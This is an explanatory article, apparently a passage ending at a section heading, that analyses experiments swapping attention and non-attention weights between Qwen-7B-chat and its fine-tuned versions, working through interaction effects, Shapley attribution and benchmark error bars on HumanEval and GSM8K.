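# Swapping attention and non-attention weights between chat and fine-tuned language models to locate what fine-tuning changed

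## The two models and the parts they can exchange

In a component swap, a researcher takes two language models with the same design, copies one group of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from one model over the corresponding group in the other, and tests the result without further training. The pair is usually a model and a fine-tuned version of it, such as a chat model and the same model after more training on code and mathematics. The fine-tuned model scores better on code and mathematics, but any of its several billion weights may have changed, and listing the changes doesn't show which of them produced the improvement. Swapping is a crude way to identify which group of weights is responsible.

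The main example is a small experiment from Alibaba. In *Mixture-of-Instructions*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained the open model Qwen-7B-chat further on dialogue, code, mathematics and tool use, then exchanged attention weights between the original and the fine-tuned versions. Interpreting this or any similar result requires knowing what the exchanged parts do and how they connect.

### From token to prediction

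A decoder-only transformer, the design behind most current language models, receives text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. Qwen-7B, described in *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023), has 32 layers and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. Its first matrix, the token embedding, holds a vector of 4,096 numbers for each vocabulary item. Each position in the text starts with the vector for its token, and the layers only add to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself; each layer reads from it through one linear projection and writes to it by adding the output of another.

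Every layer adds to the stream twice, once after an attention step and once after a feed-forward step:

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{Norm}(x'))$$

These two lines have aged well: *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a fully auditable training run, gives the same pair. The normalisation step, in the version that *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums* (2024) sets out for the Llama and Mistral models and that Qwen shares, divides the vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale $\gamma$:

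$$\mathrm{Norm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}} \odot \gamma$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vector and $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The scales are a tiny share of the weights, but they rescale the input to every attention and feed-forward step.

Attention is the only step that carries information from one position to another. The formula goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Write $u_i$ for the normalised state at position $i$. Three matrices turn it into a query $q_i = W_q u_i$, a key $k_i = W_k u_i$ and a value $v_i = W_v u_i$, and then

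$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_{j \le i}\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{Attn}(u)_i = W_o \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The dot product measures how well the query at position $i$ matches the key at an earlier position $j$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the length of a key, stops the dot products from growing with that length. Softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to one, and the condition $j \le i$ keeps later tokens out of the prediction. Attention uses these weights to average the values, and the output projection $W_o$ converts the average into an update to the stream. Qwen-7B runs 32 attention heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own 128-dimensional slice of the q, k and v matrices, and concatenates their results before applying $W_o$.

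Queries and keys determine where an attention head reads, while values and the output projection determine what it copies and in what form it writes the copy. Elhage and colleagues stress that these functions are separable. "The attention weights" therefore cover two rather different functions, which matters later when people describe the whole group as routing.

The feed-forward step treats each position separately, with the same matrices at every position. Qwen uses the gated form that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed:

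$$\mathrm{FFN}(u) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big[\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}u) \odot (W_{\mathrm{up}}u)\big]$$

The up matrix expands the vector to about 10,900 numbers. The gate matrix produces a second vector of the same length, and the Swish function, $z$ times a sigmoid of $z$, pushes the strongly negative entries of this second vector towards zero. Multiplying the two vectors keeps some entries and suppresses others. The down matrix shrinks the result back to 4,096 numbers and writes it to the stream.

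The last layer's output goes through one more normalisation and then the output head, a matrix that produces a score for each vocabulary item. A final softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Xu and colleagues divide the weights into two groups. The attention group holds the q, k, v and o matrices of every layer, and the other group holds the embedding, the feed-forward matrices, the normalisation scales and the output head. The dimensions that Bai and colleagues publish give roughly the following sizes.

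| Part of Qwen-7B | Group | Weights | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| q, k, v, o matrices | attention | 2.15 billion | 28% |
| gate, up, down matrices | non-attention | 4.29 billion | 56% |
| embedding and output head | non-attention | 1.25 billion | 16% |
| normalisation scales | non-attention | under 0.3 million | about 0% |

Swapping "everything else" moves more than two and a half times as many weights as swapping attention, so it would not be very surprising if the larger group accounted for more of a gain.

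### Base, chat and SFT models

A base model has only been pretrained, meaning it has learned to predict the next token in a huge body of text (2.4 trillion tokens for Qwen-7B). It continues documents well but handles conversation poorly. Alibaba's Qwen team advises against using its base model Qwen2.5-7B for conversation without further training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual next step. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of example prompts with the desired answers, and only the answer tokens count towards the loss. Training raises $\log P(y \mid s, x)$, where $s$ is the system prompt (a standing instruction at the top of the conversation), $x$ is the question and $y$ is the answer. Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on people's preferences between answers, supplies the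 reward. A chat model is the result of one or both of these stages.

Xu and colleagues use "SFT model" to mean Qwen-7B-chat after further SFT. The chat model had already been through SFT, so swapping weights between the two can reveal only what the further training changed, not how a base model became a chat model. Other researchers pair a base model with its fine-tuned descendant, so "SFT model" always means fine-tuned relative to the starting model of the experiment.

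Two models must share an architecture to exchange parts, since every matrix must have the same shape as the one it replaces, but a shared architecture isn't enough. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged set of axes: one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. (The learned scales $\gamma$ must first be folded into the neighbouring matrices.) Two models that start from different random weights therefore can't be expected to end up with the same axes. If the attention matrices of one were put into the other, they would read from directions that don't carry the information they were trained to use, even if both models were excellent and had identical dimensions.

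Common ancestry removes most of this problem. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights, and therefore its axes, and usually changes them only slightly. When Bai and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen for chat, the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, peaked at $2 \times 10^{-6}$, compared with $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pretraining, and the run lasted only 4,000 steps. Most signals from the parent's feed-forward layers should therefore still lie along the axes that the fine-tuned model's attention matrices use. Some mismatch may remain, because parts that train together can come to depend on each other's changes (co-adaptation), and a low learning rate doesn't rule that out.

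### Four models from two

Let $A$ be the attention weights, $N$ the non-attention weights, and $f(A, N)$ the model that combines them. Each set of weights can come from the chat model (subscript $c$) or the SFT model (subscript $s$), so there are four possible models.

| Model | What it is | Seen from the chat model | Seen from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f(A_c, N_c)$ | chat model | unchanged | both groups reverted |
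| $f(A_s, N_c)$ | hybrid | attention inserted | non-attention reverted |
| $f(A_c, N_s)$ | hybrid | non-attention inserted | attention reverted |
| $f(A_s, N_s)$ | SFT model | both groups inserted | unchanged |

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the same operation for parts of any size. Its replacement function takes the chosen weights from the specialised model and all the rest from the base model, with no averaging and no repair afterwards. Shao and Wu (2025) build mixtures of this kind from mathematics models in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, and initially expected them to produce nonsense.

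Insertion puts a fine-tuned group of weights into the starting model to test whether that group is sufficient for a gain. Reversion puts an original group back into the fine-tuned model to test whether the fine-tuned version was necessary. In practice, sufficiency and necessity are matters of degree, since a hybrid may keep a third of a gain, keep all of it, or score below both the starting and fine-tuned models.

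With only two groups, these are not separate experiments. The hybrid $f(A_s, N_c)$ is the chat model with new attention, and it is also the SFT model with its old non-attention weights put back. Let $S$ be a model's score on some test and $G = S(A_s, N_s) - S(A_c, N_c)$ the full gain from fine-tuning. Inserting attention gains $S(A_s, N_c) - S(A_c, N_c)$. Reverting the non-attention weights loses $S(A_s, N_s) - S(A_s, N_c)$. Add these and the hybrid's score cancels:

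$$\text{gain from inserting } A \; + \; \text{loss from reverting } N \; = \; G$$

Suppose a chat model scores 40, its SFT descendant scores 60, and the hybrid with the new attention weights and the old non-attention weights scores 45. Giving the chat model the new attention weights then raises its score by 5 points, and taking the new non-attention weights out of the SFT model lowers its score by 15. Both differences are calculated from the same hybrid score, so they are not two findings that support each other. The only other measurement available is the score of the other hybrid, which has the old attention weights and the new non-attention weights.

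The equivalence disappears when the weights are divided more finely. Splitting them into three groups gives six hybrids, of which three insert a single group and three revert a single group. Sun and colleagues divide the weights much further, transplanting single attention heads and single feed-forward neurons. Inserting one head into the base model is then a different test from reverting that head in the specialised model, and the two can give different results.

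The coarse split has the advantage of keeping all the matrices inside an attention step together, and likewise all those inside a feed-forward step, so the new and old weights interact only through the residual stream. The normalisation scales are the exception. They are part of $N$, but one set is applied directly before q, k and v, so transplanted attention receives its input through the other model's scales.

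### Routing and storage

Most people who work with transformers expect attention to route information between tokens and feed-forward layers to store the model's knowledge. On this view, swapping the attention weights would change how information moves between tokens, and swapping the remaining weights would change the stored knowledge.

The idea that feed-forward layers act as storage comes mostly from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They observed that a feed-forward layer is structured much like a lookup table. The rows of its first matrix act as keys that match patterns in the input, and the rows of its second act as values that the layer adds to its output in proportion to the match. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and retrieved the training passages that activated each key most strongly.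 Graduate students found at least one pattern in the passages for every key, ranging from phrases ending in a particular word to passages about television shows. But even in the upper layers, a value's top predicted token matched the token that followed its key's strongest trigger only about 3.5% of the time, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but also far from what a table of facts would give.

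The idea that attention routes information comes largely from Elhage and colleagues, who describe moving information as the fundamental action of an attention head. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) still places factual recall primarily in the feed-forward layers. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) also assign processing within a position to those layers and movement between positions to attention, though they add that attention processes what it moves.

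Experiments that remove or freeze part of a model support a weaker version of this claim. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) trained small models without feed-forward layers. Deleting the layers raised the prediction loss by 0.47 nats, a large increase. When they used the freed parameters for extra attention layers, the increase shrank to about 0.006 nats, concentrated on tokens where the context offers little help and the model must rely on its weights. In the attention-only models, the content that would have accumulated in the feed-forward matrices appeared in the output projection. They conclude that feed-forward layers tend to store this content but are not the only place it can be stored. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by freezing parts of the model. Memorisation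 suffers most when the feed-forward layers cannot learn, but models memorise best when both attention and feed-forward layers learn.

How well a model learns with one part frozen also depends on the task. In *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026), tiny transformers learned to add seven to a number perfectly with either the attention or the feed-forward layers frozen at their random starting values. On modular addition, transformers with ordinary feed-forward layers scored 100% with attention frozen, but only 3.9% with the feed-forward layers frozen. When the frozen feed-forward layers were gated, the score averaged 58.5% and varied greatly between runs.

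These models were all trained from scratch, most of them are very small, and the results don't settle where *fine-tuning* makes its changes. Even if the storage picture is exactly right, training on mathematics might add new procedures to the feed-forward layers, or it might train attention to make better use of procedures already there. Predicting the outcome of a swap therefore also requires a view about what the new skill consists of. Xu and colleagues more or less assume the storage picture when they attribute one hybrid's poor scores to new attention failing to extract knowledge from the old feed-forward layers. That may be correct, but the hypothesis is one of the things a swap should test, so we can't assume it when interpreting the result.

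### The two benchmarks

The Qwen swap experiment uses HumanEval to measure coding and GSM8K to measure mathematics. HumanEval has 164 short Python problems. The model is given the opening of a function and a description of what it should do, then writes the body, which must pass automatic tests. The score, "pass@1", is the share of problems the model solves with one attempt at each. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, all school-level math word problems, and the score is the share of correct final answers. Frontier models now solve nearly all of both sets (in Xu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 already scored 86.6% on HumanEval and 92.0% on GSM8K), so the benchmarks are mainly useful for weaker models like the 7-billion-parameter ones here.

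GSM8K can show smaller changes than HumanEval because it has more problems. One problem counts for less than a tenth of a percentage point on GSM8K and 0.6 points on HumanEval. Qwen-7B-chat's starting HumanEval score of 37.2% means it solved 61 problems, and a hybrid that solves five more gains three points.

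## The Qwen-7B-chat swap experiment and its arithmetic

Xu and colleagues ran their swap as a side experiment in a paper about mixing training data. They wanted one 7-billion-parameter model that was good at dialogue, code, mathematics and tool use, but training on a single skill weakened others. Fine-tuning Qwen-7B-chat on code alone raised its HumanEval score from 37.2% to 56.1% but cut its GSM8K score from 50.3% to 34.0%. Fine-tuning on mathematics alone raised GSM8K to 71.8% and cut HumanEval to 22.5%. So they compared four recipes for training on all the data together, then exchanged attention weights between Qwen-7B-chat and each resulting SFT model.

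### Four ways to mix the training data

All the recipes draw on the same open datasets: about 200,000 dialogues, 350,000 coding examples and 660,000 mathematics examples, plus several collections of tool-use examples. Each task has its own system prompt, such as "You are a programmer" for coding and the default, "You are a helpful assistant", for dialogues. The recipes differ in how they arrange examples within the training sequences, which hold up to 8,192 tokens.

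- The sequential recipe puts one example in each sequence and fills the rest with padding, which doesn't count towards the loss. (The name has nothing to do with training on one task after another.)
- The packed recipe puts several examples end to end, which wastes less space.
- The balanced recipe also packs, but draws on all four tasks for each sequence, so every training step works on all of them at once.
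- Mixture-of-Instructions (MoI) is the balanced recipe with one change: the example with the default system prompt always comes first in the sequence.

Xu and colleagues based that last change on plots of how strongly each token attends to each earlier one. From the middle layers onwards, tokens attend heavily to the start of the sequence. If the default prompt is there, the coding and mathematics examples further along can attend to it during training, and the researchers hope the model will then show those skills under the default prompt. Their benchmark tests all use the default prompt, so this should help the MoI model's scores.

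The recipes also differ in learning rate, which complicates comparisons between them. The sequential recipe used $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and the other three used $4 \times 10^{-5}$. These rates are ten and twenty times the peak rate Bai and colleagues used when they first turned Qwen into a chat model, so there is less reason here to assume that fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly.

### What the hybrids scored

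The sequential and MoI recipes give the sharpest contrast. In the table, "rest" means all the non-attention weights, "old" means weights from Qwen-7B-chat, and "new" means weights from the SFT model.

| Weights | Sequential, HumanEval | Sequential, GSM8K | MoI, HumanEval | MoI, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| old attention, old rest (chat model) | 37.2 | 50.3 | 37.2 | 50.3 |
| new attention, old rest | 42.7 | 62.9 | 32.9 | 47.4 |
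| old attention, new rest | 48.8 | 50.5 | 44.5 | 50.0 |
| new attention, new rest (SFT model) | 50.6 | 69.2 | 60.4 | 74.5 |

The other two complete SFT models fall between these. An earlier version of the paper reports 56.1% on HumanEval and 71.3% on GSM8K for the packed model, and 55.5% and 71.9% for the balanced model.

Each sequential hybrid scores between the chat model and the SFT model. For mathematics, the new attention weights alone produce two-thirds of the gain, while the new non-attention weights, a much larger group, produce almost none alone. For code, the non-attention weights do better.

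MoI produced the best SFT model but the worst hybrids. Swapping its new attention weights into the chat model slightly lowers the scores on both benchmarks, while swapping in its new non-attention weights improves only the HumanEval score. With both groups of weights, the model solves about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. With either group alone, it solves no more than the original chat model, which solves about half.

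### The interaction

A little arithmetic makes this precise. Using the earlier notation, let $a$ be the gain from inserting the new attention weights into the chat model, and $n$ the gain from inserting the new non-attention weights:

$$a = S(A_s, N_c) - S(A_c, N_c), \qquad n = S(A_c, N_s) - S(A_c, N_c)$$

If the two groups contributed independently, the full gain $G$ would equal $a + n$. The interaction $i$ is whatever remains:

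$$i = G - a - n = S(A_s, N_s) - S(A_s, N_c) - S(A_c, N_s) + S(A_c, N_c)$$

Regrouping the four scores gives a more intuitive version:

$$i = \big[S(A_s, N_s) - S(A_c, N_s)\big] - \big[S(A_s, N_c) - S(A_c, N_c)\big]$$

The first bracket is how much the new attention weights change the score when the rest of the model is also new, and the second is how much they change it when the rest is old. For MoI on GSM8K, these are +24.5 and −2.9 points, a difference of 27.4. The effect of the new attention weights here depends heavily on the rest of the model.

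| Recipe and benchmark | Full gain $G$ | New attention alone $a$ | New rest alone $n$ | Interaction $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, HumanEval | 13.4 | 5.5 | 11.6 | −3.7 |
| Sequential, GSM8K | 18.9 | 12.6 | 0.2 | 6.1 |
| MoI, HumanEval | 23.2 | −4.3 | 7.3 | 20.2 |
| MoI, GSM8K | 24.2 | −2.9 | −0.3 | 27.4 |

The chat model solves 61 HumanEval problems and the MoI model solves 99, a gain of 38. Inserting the new attention weights alone loses 7 problems, and inserting the new non-attention weights alone gains 12, so 33 of the 38 appear only when both are present. For the sequential recipe, the full gain is 22 problems. The separate gains are 9 and 19, which add up to 28, so the interaction (the full gain minus this sum) is −6. A negative interaction means the separate gains overlap, because on some problems either new group of weights would have been enough.

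Some interaction is to be expected from the way the benchmarks count success. A word problem has several steps, and one mistake spoils the answer. Suppose that solving a problem takes two independent steps, one of which depends only on attention and the other only on the rest of the model. The success rates then multiply, and one can predict the SFT model's score from the other three:

$$S(A_s, N_s) = \frac{S(A_s, N_c)\, S(A_c, N_s)}{S(A_c, N_c)}$$

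For the sequential recipe, this model predicts 56.0% on HumanEval and 63.2% on GSM8K. The actual scores are 50.6% and 69.2%, so the fit is rough, about five points too high on HumanEval and six too low on GSM8K. For MoI, it predicts 39.4% and 47.1%, but the actual scores are 60.4% and 74.5%. No model of this kind can explain the MoI result on GSM8K, because if neither group of new weights improves its own step, the two together can't improve the product. The new attention weights must do something that improves the score only when the other weights have also changed.

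### Insertion, reversion and an even split

Insertion and reversion use the same two hybrids here, so they must rank the two weight groups the same way. Reverting attention in the SFT model loses $a + i$, and reverting the rest loses $n + i$. Both losses include the interaction $i$, so the gap between the groups is the same as with insertion. For MoI on HumanEval, insertion gives −4.3 points for attention and 7.3 for the rest, while reversion gives 15.9 and 27.5. The rest is ahead by 11.6 points either way, which is the difference between the two hybrids' scores.

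The ranking of the *recipes* can depend on whether new attention weights are inserted or old ones are restored. On HumanEval, the sequential recipe made the most important changes to attention as measured by insertion. Its attention weights raise the chat model's score by 5.5 points, while MoI's lower it by 4.3. MoI ranks first by reversion, because restoring the old attention weights lowers the MoI model's score by 15.9 points and the sequential model's by only 1.8, or three problems. These two recipes also change places on GSM8K, where the sequential recipe leads by insertion (12.6 against −2.9) and MoI leads by reversion (24.5 against 18.7).

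Both results are correct because the two tests measure different things. The sequential recipe's new attention weights are useful on their own but nearly dispensable for code, because the model can solve most of the same problems with only the other new weights. MoI's new attention weights are useless on their own but essential in the finished model. Running only one of the tests would therefore give a misleading picture of how MoI changed attention.

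A common way to avoid choosing is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. It takes every order in which the players could join, records what each adds on joining, and averages. With two groups there are only two orders. Attention adds $a$ if it goes in first and $a + i$ if it goes in second, so its share is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a + (a + i)\big] = a + \tfrac{i}{2}, \qquad \phi_N = n + \tfrac{i}{2}$$

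The shares add up to the full gain because each includes half of the interaction, so the table doesn't show how large the interaction is. For MoI on HumanEval, attention gets 5.8 points and the non-attention weights get 17.4. For the sequential recipe, attention gets about 3.7 and the non-attention weights about 9.8. Attention's proportion of the gain is almost the same in both recipes, at 25% for MoI and 27% for the sequential recipe.

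That similarity is an artefact of averaging. In the sequential model, each group of weights improves the score on its own and the gains overlap slightly, while in the MoI model neither group adds much without the other. The Shapley value credits MoI's attention weights with 5.8 points, but no swap produces that gain. Inserting them lowers the score by 4.3 points, and removing them lowers it by 15.9. The averages are a valid way to divide up the total gain, but when the interaction accounts for most of it, as it does here, the interaction should be reported separately.

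### How much of this is noise

HumanEval's 164 problems are a small sample of the coding problems one might set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating benchmark questions as a random draw from a much larger pool and reporting the standard error, the typical distance between a score on the drawn questions and the score on the whole pool. For a score $p$ on $n$ right-or-wrong questions it is

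$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives 3.8 points for the chat model on HumanEval and 1.4 points on GSM8K.

Comparing two scores adds the errors of both, unless the comparison is paired, meaning it takes into account that both models answered the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so an unlucky draw of questions lowers both scores, and its effect partly cancels out of the difference. Calculating exactly how much cancels requires each model's result on each question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a rule of thumb from more than a hundred thousand pairs of models that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single score. For a model scoring near 50% on HumanEval, Wang calculates that a difference must be about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level without pairing,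 and about 8 points with it.

The interaction combines four scores, so its standard error would be twice that of a single score if the four errors were independent. Wang's rule amounts to assuming a correlation of one half between any two models, which reduces the factor from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$. The thresholds are roughly as follows.

| Points needed for significance at the 5% level | HumanEval | GSM8K |
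|---|---|---|
| difference between two scores, unpaired | 11 | 3.8 |
| difference between two scores, paired | 8 | 2.7 |
| interaction, unpaired | 15 | 5.3 |
| interaction, paired | 11 | 3.7 |

The paired figures may still be too strict, because a hybrid shares a large part of its weights with each parent, and Wang expects closely related models to agree on more questions than typical pairs do.

Xu and colleagues generated answers with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so running the same model twice should give the same score. That makes the scores repeatable without making them more precise. Miller warns that removing randomness in this way can move the variation somewhere worse. Take a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Greedy decoding turns every chance above one half into a certain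 success and every other into a certain failure, which triples the variation between questions, and that is the part no amount of repeated sampling can average away. (Someone who cares only about these particular 164 problems can ignore all of this, and for them a loss of seven problems is a loss of seven problems.)

The MoI interactions, 20.2 points on HumanEval and 27.4 on GSM8K, are well above even the unpaired thresholds. MoI's interaction also exceeds the sequential recipe's by 23.9 points on HumanEval, more than the 18 or so that unpaired errors would require. The sequential recipe gains 12.6 points on GSM8K from attention alone, far more than noise would explain, and 11.6 points on HumanEval from the non-attention weights, just above the unpaired threshold.

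Sampling error could account for MoI's loss of 4.3 points on HumanEval from new attention, for the sequential recipe's gain of 5.5, and for that recipe's negative interaction of −3.7. The 7.3 points that MoI's new non-attention weights add on HumanEval fall just short of statistical significance. MoI's 2.9-point loss on GSM8K passes the paired threshold but not the unpaired one. This is weak support, because four recipes with two hybrids each on two benchmarks give sixteen hybrid scores, and about one false positive is expected among sixteen at this significance level.

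The ranking of the two groups is also less certain than it looks. On HumanEval, the sequential recipe's new non-attention weights beat its new attention weights by ten problems, or 6.1 points, which is within the noise. MoI's non-attention weights have a clear lead of 11.6 points on that benchmark. On GSM8K, the sequential recipe's attention weights have a clear lead of 12.4 points. MoI's attention weights bring no gain in mathematics, which contradicts any general theory that fine-tuning puts mathematics into attention and code into the feed-forward layers.

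Qwen's page for the chat model lists scores for compressed copies, which give a sense of scale. Rounding the weights to 8 bits lowers HumanEval from 37.2% to 34.8% and GSM8K from 50.3% to 48.3%. Rounding to 4 bits lowers HumanEval to 29.9% but leaves GSM8K at 49.7%. The small losses from inserting MoI's attention weights are about as large as these rounding losses, so they don't justify a theory about attention.

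The same page gives the uncompressed model's scores as 37.2% and 50.3%, which exactly match the baseline in the swap table, so Xu and colleagues may have copied them instead of running the model themselves. Their main results also suggest copying. They list the chat model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, as 57.0% and label it zero-shot, meaning that the prompt contains no worked examples. Qwen reports 57.0% with five worked examples and 55.8% with none.

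A borrowed baseline would matter because small differences in prompts and answer-checking change scores. If Xu and colleagues' own setup would have scored the chat model $\delta$ points lower, then $a$ and $n$ are each $\delta$ points too small in the table and $i$ is $\delta$ points too large. Reversion losses wouldn't change because they don't involve the chat model's score. The shift could easily erase MoI's small negative numbers. But to erase MoI's interaction on HumanEval, the chat model's true score would have to be around 17%, which is hard to believe when Qwen measured it at 37%.

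### One training run per recipe

These error bars don't cover variation between training runs. Repeating a recipe with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples, produces a somewhat different model. Each row of the swap table comes from a single run, so a difference between MoI and the sequential recipe could in principle be due to variation between runs rather than the recipes.

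Estimates of this variation for complete models disagree. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) repeated data generation and fine-tuning four times for each of three models of about this size. On a test of code that uses an unfamiliar library, it found standard deviations between 0.33 and 1.49 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) held the data and settings fixed, varied only the seed, and found a spread about twice the error bar people usually quote. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the fine-tuning of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, also reports noticeable differences between seeds and advises running more than one. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports 1.1 points on HumanEval and 0.4 on GSM8K, the same two benchmarks, but those figures come from ten models pretrained from scratch that solved only about 12% and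 4% of the problems.

On GSM8K, twice the sampling error would be nearly three points, which could account for MoI's 2.9-point loss but is far too small to account for the 27.4-point interaction. The paper's own GSM8K scores for the MoI model differ by a similar amount, with 72.4% in an earlier version and 74.5% in the swap table. Retraining or retesting could explain that difference.

Hybrids may vary more than complete models, however. Training pushes every run towards a low loss for the complete model, but not towards a particular division of labour between attention and the other weights. Two MoI runs could both end near 74% on GSM8K but split the work differently, with only one producing useful attention weights. The interaction would then depend on the run as much as on the recipe. Three runs of each recipe would do much to settle whether this happens, and would take only modest compute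 for 7-billion-parameter models.

### Did the new attention stop fitting the old layers?

Xu and colleagues think the MoI hybrid performs poorly because MoI changed attention so much that it no longer works with the old feed-forward layers.

The researchers had reasons to suspect attention before they swapped any weights. The project grew out of a coding question that asked for the Boyer–Moore voting algorithm, which finds the majority element of a list in one pass with almost no memory. Qwen-7B-chat answered with a less efficient method that counted elements. Fine-tuning on 2,612 problems from the programming site LeetCode, including this problem and its solution, didn't fix the answer. Repeating the fine-tuning with the system prompt "You are a programmer" fixed it. The attention plots also changed, showing less attention on the prompt and more on the algorithm itself.

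These plots are weaker evidence about weights than they appear. Earlier feed-forward layers help shape the queries and keys, so changing only the feed-forward weights would change the plots too. A swap is a better test because it moves the attention matrices themselves.

The MoI hybrid with new attention and old feed-forward layers keeps most of the chat model's ability. It solves the equivalent of 54 HumanEval problems, against the chat model's 61, and its GSM8K score is 94% of the chat model's. If the new attention weights could no longer use what the old feed-forward layers hold, these scores should have fallen much further. The hybrid does gain nothing from attention weights that are indispensable in the MoI model, which seems to support the reading that the two parts don't fit together. But the new abilities may simply depend on changes to both the attention weights and the feed-forward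 layers.

The interaction measures how much better the two new groups do together than apart. It is also symmetric, so exchanging $A$ and $N$ in the formula leaves it unchanged. The same 27.4 points could mean that MoI changed the feed-forward layers so much that the old attention weights no longer work with them. The hybrid with old attention scores 50.0% on GSM8K, no better than the chat model, so the numbers fit this explanation as well as they fit Xu and colleagues' view that attention is responsible.

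Inserting the new non-attention weights from balanced training into the chat model *lowers* its GSM8K score by 6.3 points, to 44.0%, which is well outside sampling error. This hybrid keeps the chat model's attention weights, so new attention weights can't explain the drop. Balanced training uses the same data, sampling and learning rate as MoI and differs only in that MoI puts the default-prompt example first. If that reordering were what made the attention and non-attention weights incompatible, balanced training's non-attention weights should have transferred better than MoI's, but they transferred worse (MoI's reduce the score by only 0.3 points).

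Larger weight changes overall could produce the same pattern without any special role for attention. Write $\Delta A$ and $\Delta N$ for the changes that fine-tuning makes to the two groups. For a smooth measure of performance, such as the probability of the correct answer, and for small changes,

$$S(A_s, N_s) \approx S(A_c, N_c) + g_A \cdot \Delta A + g_N \cdot \Delta N + \Delta A^{\top} H\, \Delta N$$

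Here $g_A$ and $g_N$ give the direct effect of changing each group, and $H$ describes how the effect of one change depends on the other. The formula leaves out curvature within each group. Doubling both changes doubles the direct effects but quadruples the interaction, which is the last term. A recipe that moves all the weights further should therefore show more interaction relative to its separate gains, even if it moves attention and non-attention weights in the same proportion.

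MoI used twice the sequential recipe's learning rate, so it may well have moved the weights further, though packing puts more examples into each sequence and can leave fewer training steps. Xu and colleagues also suggest that the sequential recipe did best on tool use because its input format most resembles what the chat model saw in its original fine-tuning. If so, it may have needed smaller weight changes. Measuring $\Delta A$ and $\Delta N$ for each recipe would be easy. A stronger test would be to shrink MoI's changes to the size of the sequential recipe's before swapping, and see whether the interaction shrinks too.

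Even a score well below the original chat model's could have causes other than mismatched parts. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on dialogue alone, its HumanEval score fell from 37.2% to 22.5%, even though all its parts had trained together. The balanced recipe's non-attention weights may also contain a change that harms mathematics, which the new attention weights compensate for. Hybrids can also fail for simpler reasons, such as giving a correct answer in a format that the grader rejects.

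The table also does not isolate the effect of the feed-forward layers, because the swap moves the embeddings, the normalisation scales and the output head along with them. The scales especially complicate claims about attention. When the fine-tuned attention weights are placed in the chat model, they receive their input through the chat model's scales, and a performance drop caused by that mismatch would look exactly like one caused by a mismatch with the chat model's feed-forward layers. Swapping the feed-forward matrices alone, and then the scales alone, would distinguish these cases, and each test requires only copying some weights and rerunning the benchmarks.

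### Instruction following is not in the table

HumanEval and GSM8K score only whether an answer is correct, not whether the model kept to a requested length, style or structure. The swap results therefore don't show whether instruction following resides in attention or elsewhere, though attention may seem a natural place for it because it directs the model towards parts of its prompt.

The paper's dialogue benchmark would not have helped much either. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10 for 80 two-part questions, the chat model scores 5.65 on the first part and 4.51 on the second, and the MoI model scores 5.68 and 4.62. These gains, about a tenth of a point at most, are too small to divide between attention and the other weights. The gains are larger on the "Instruct" portion of the T-Eval benchmark, which tests how well a model follows instructions for calling tools. Scores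 there rise from 67.6 for the chat model to 78.1 for MoI and 83.7 for the sequential recipe. Scoring a swap on that portion would be the obvious experiment to add, and it would compare two recipes whose attention weights behave very differently on GSM8K.

No one appears to have published a replication of the Qwen-7B-chat swap, with MoI or any of the other recipes. However, a method called TAIA deliberately builds the kind of hybrid that did so badly here, with fine-tuned attention weights and the chat model's original weights everywhere else.

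## Swaps of whole component types in other models

In *TAIA* (short for "training all parameters but inferring with only attention"), Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a chat model in the usual way, then restore the original feed-forward weights before using it. Unlike Xu's MoI hybrid, Jiang's hybrids nearly always score above both the starting model and the SFT model. Much of the difference between Xu's and Jiang's results comes from the training data. Fine-tuning on Jiang's data made several models worse, so restoring the old weights could undo some of the harm.

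### Restoring the old feed-forward layers

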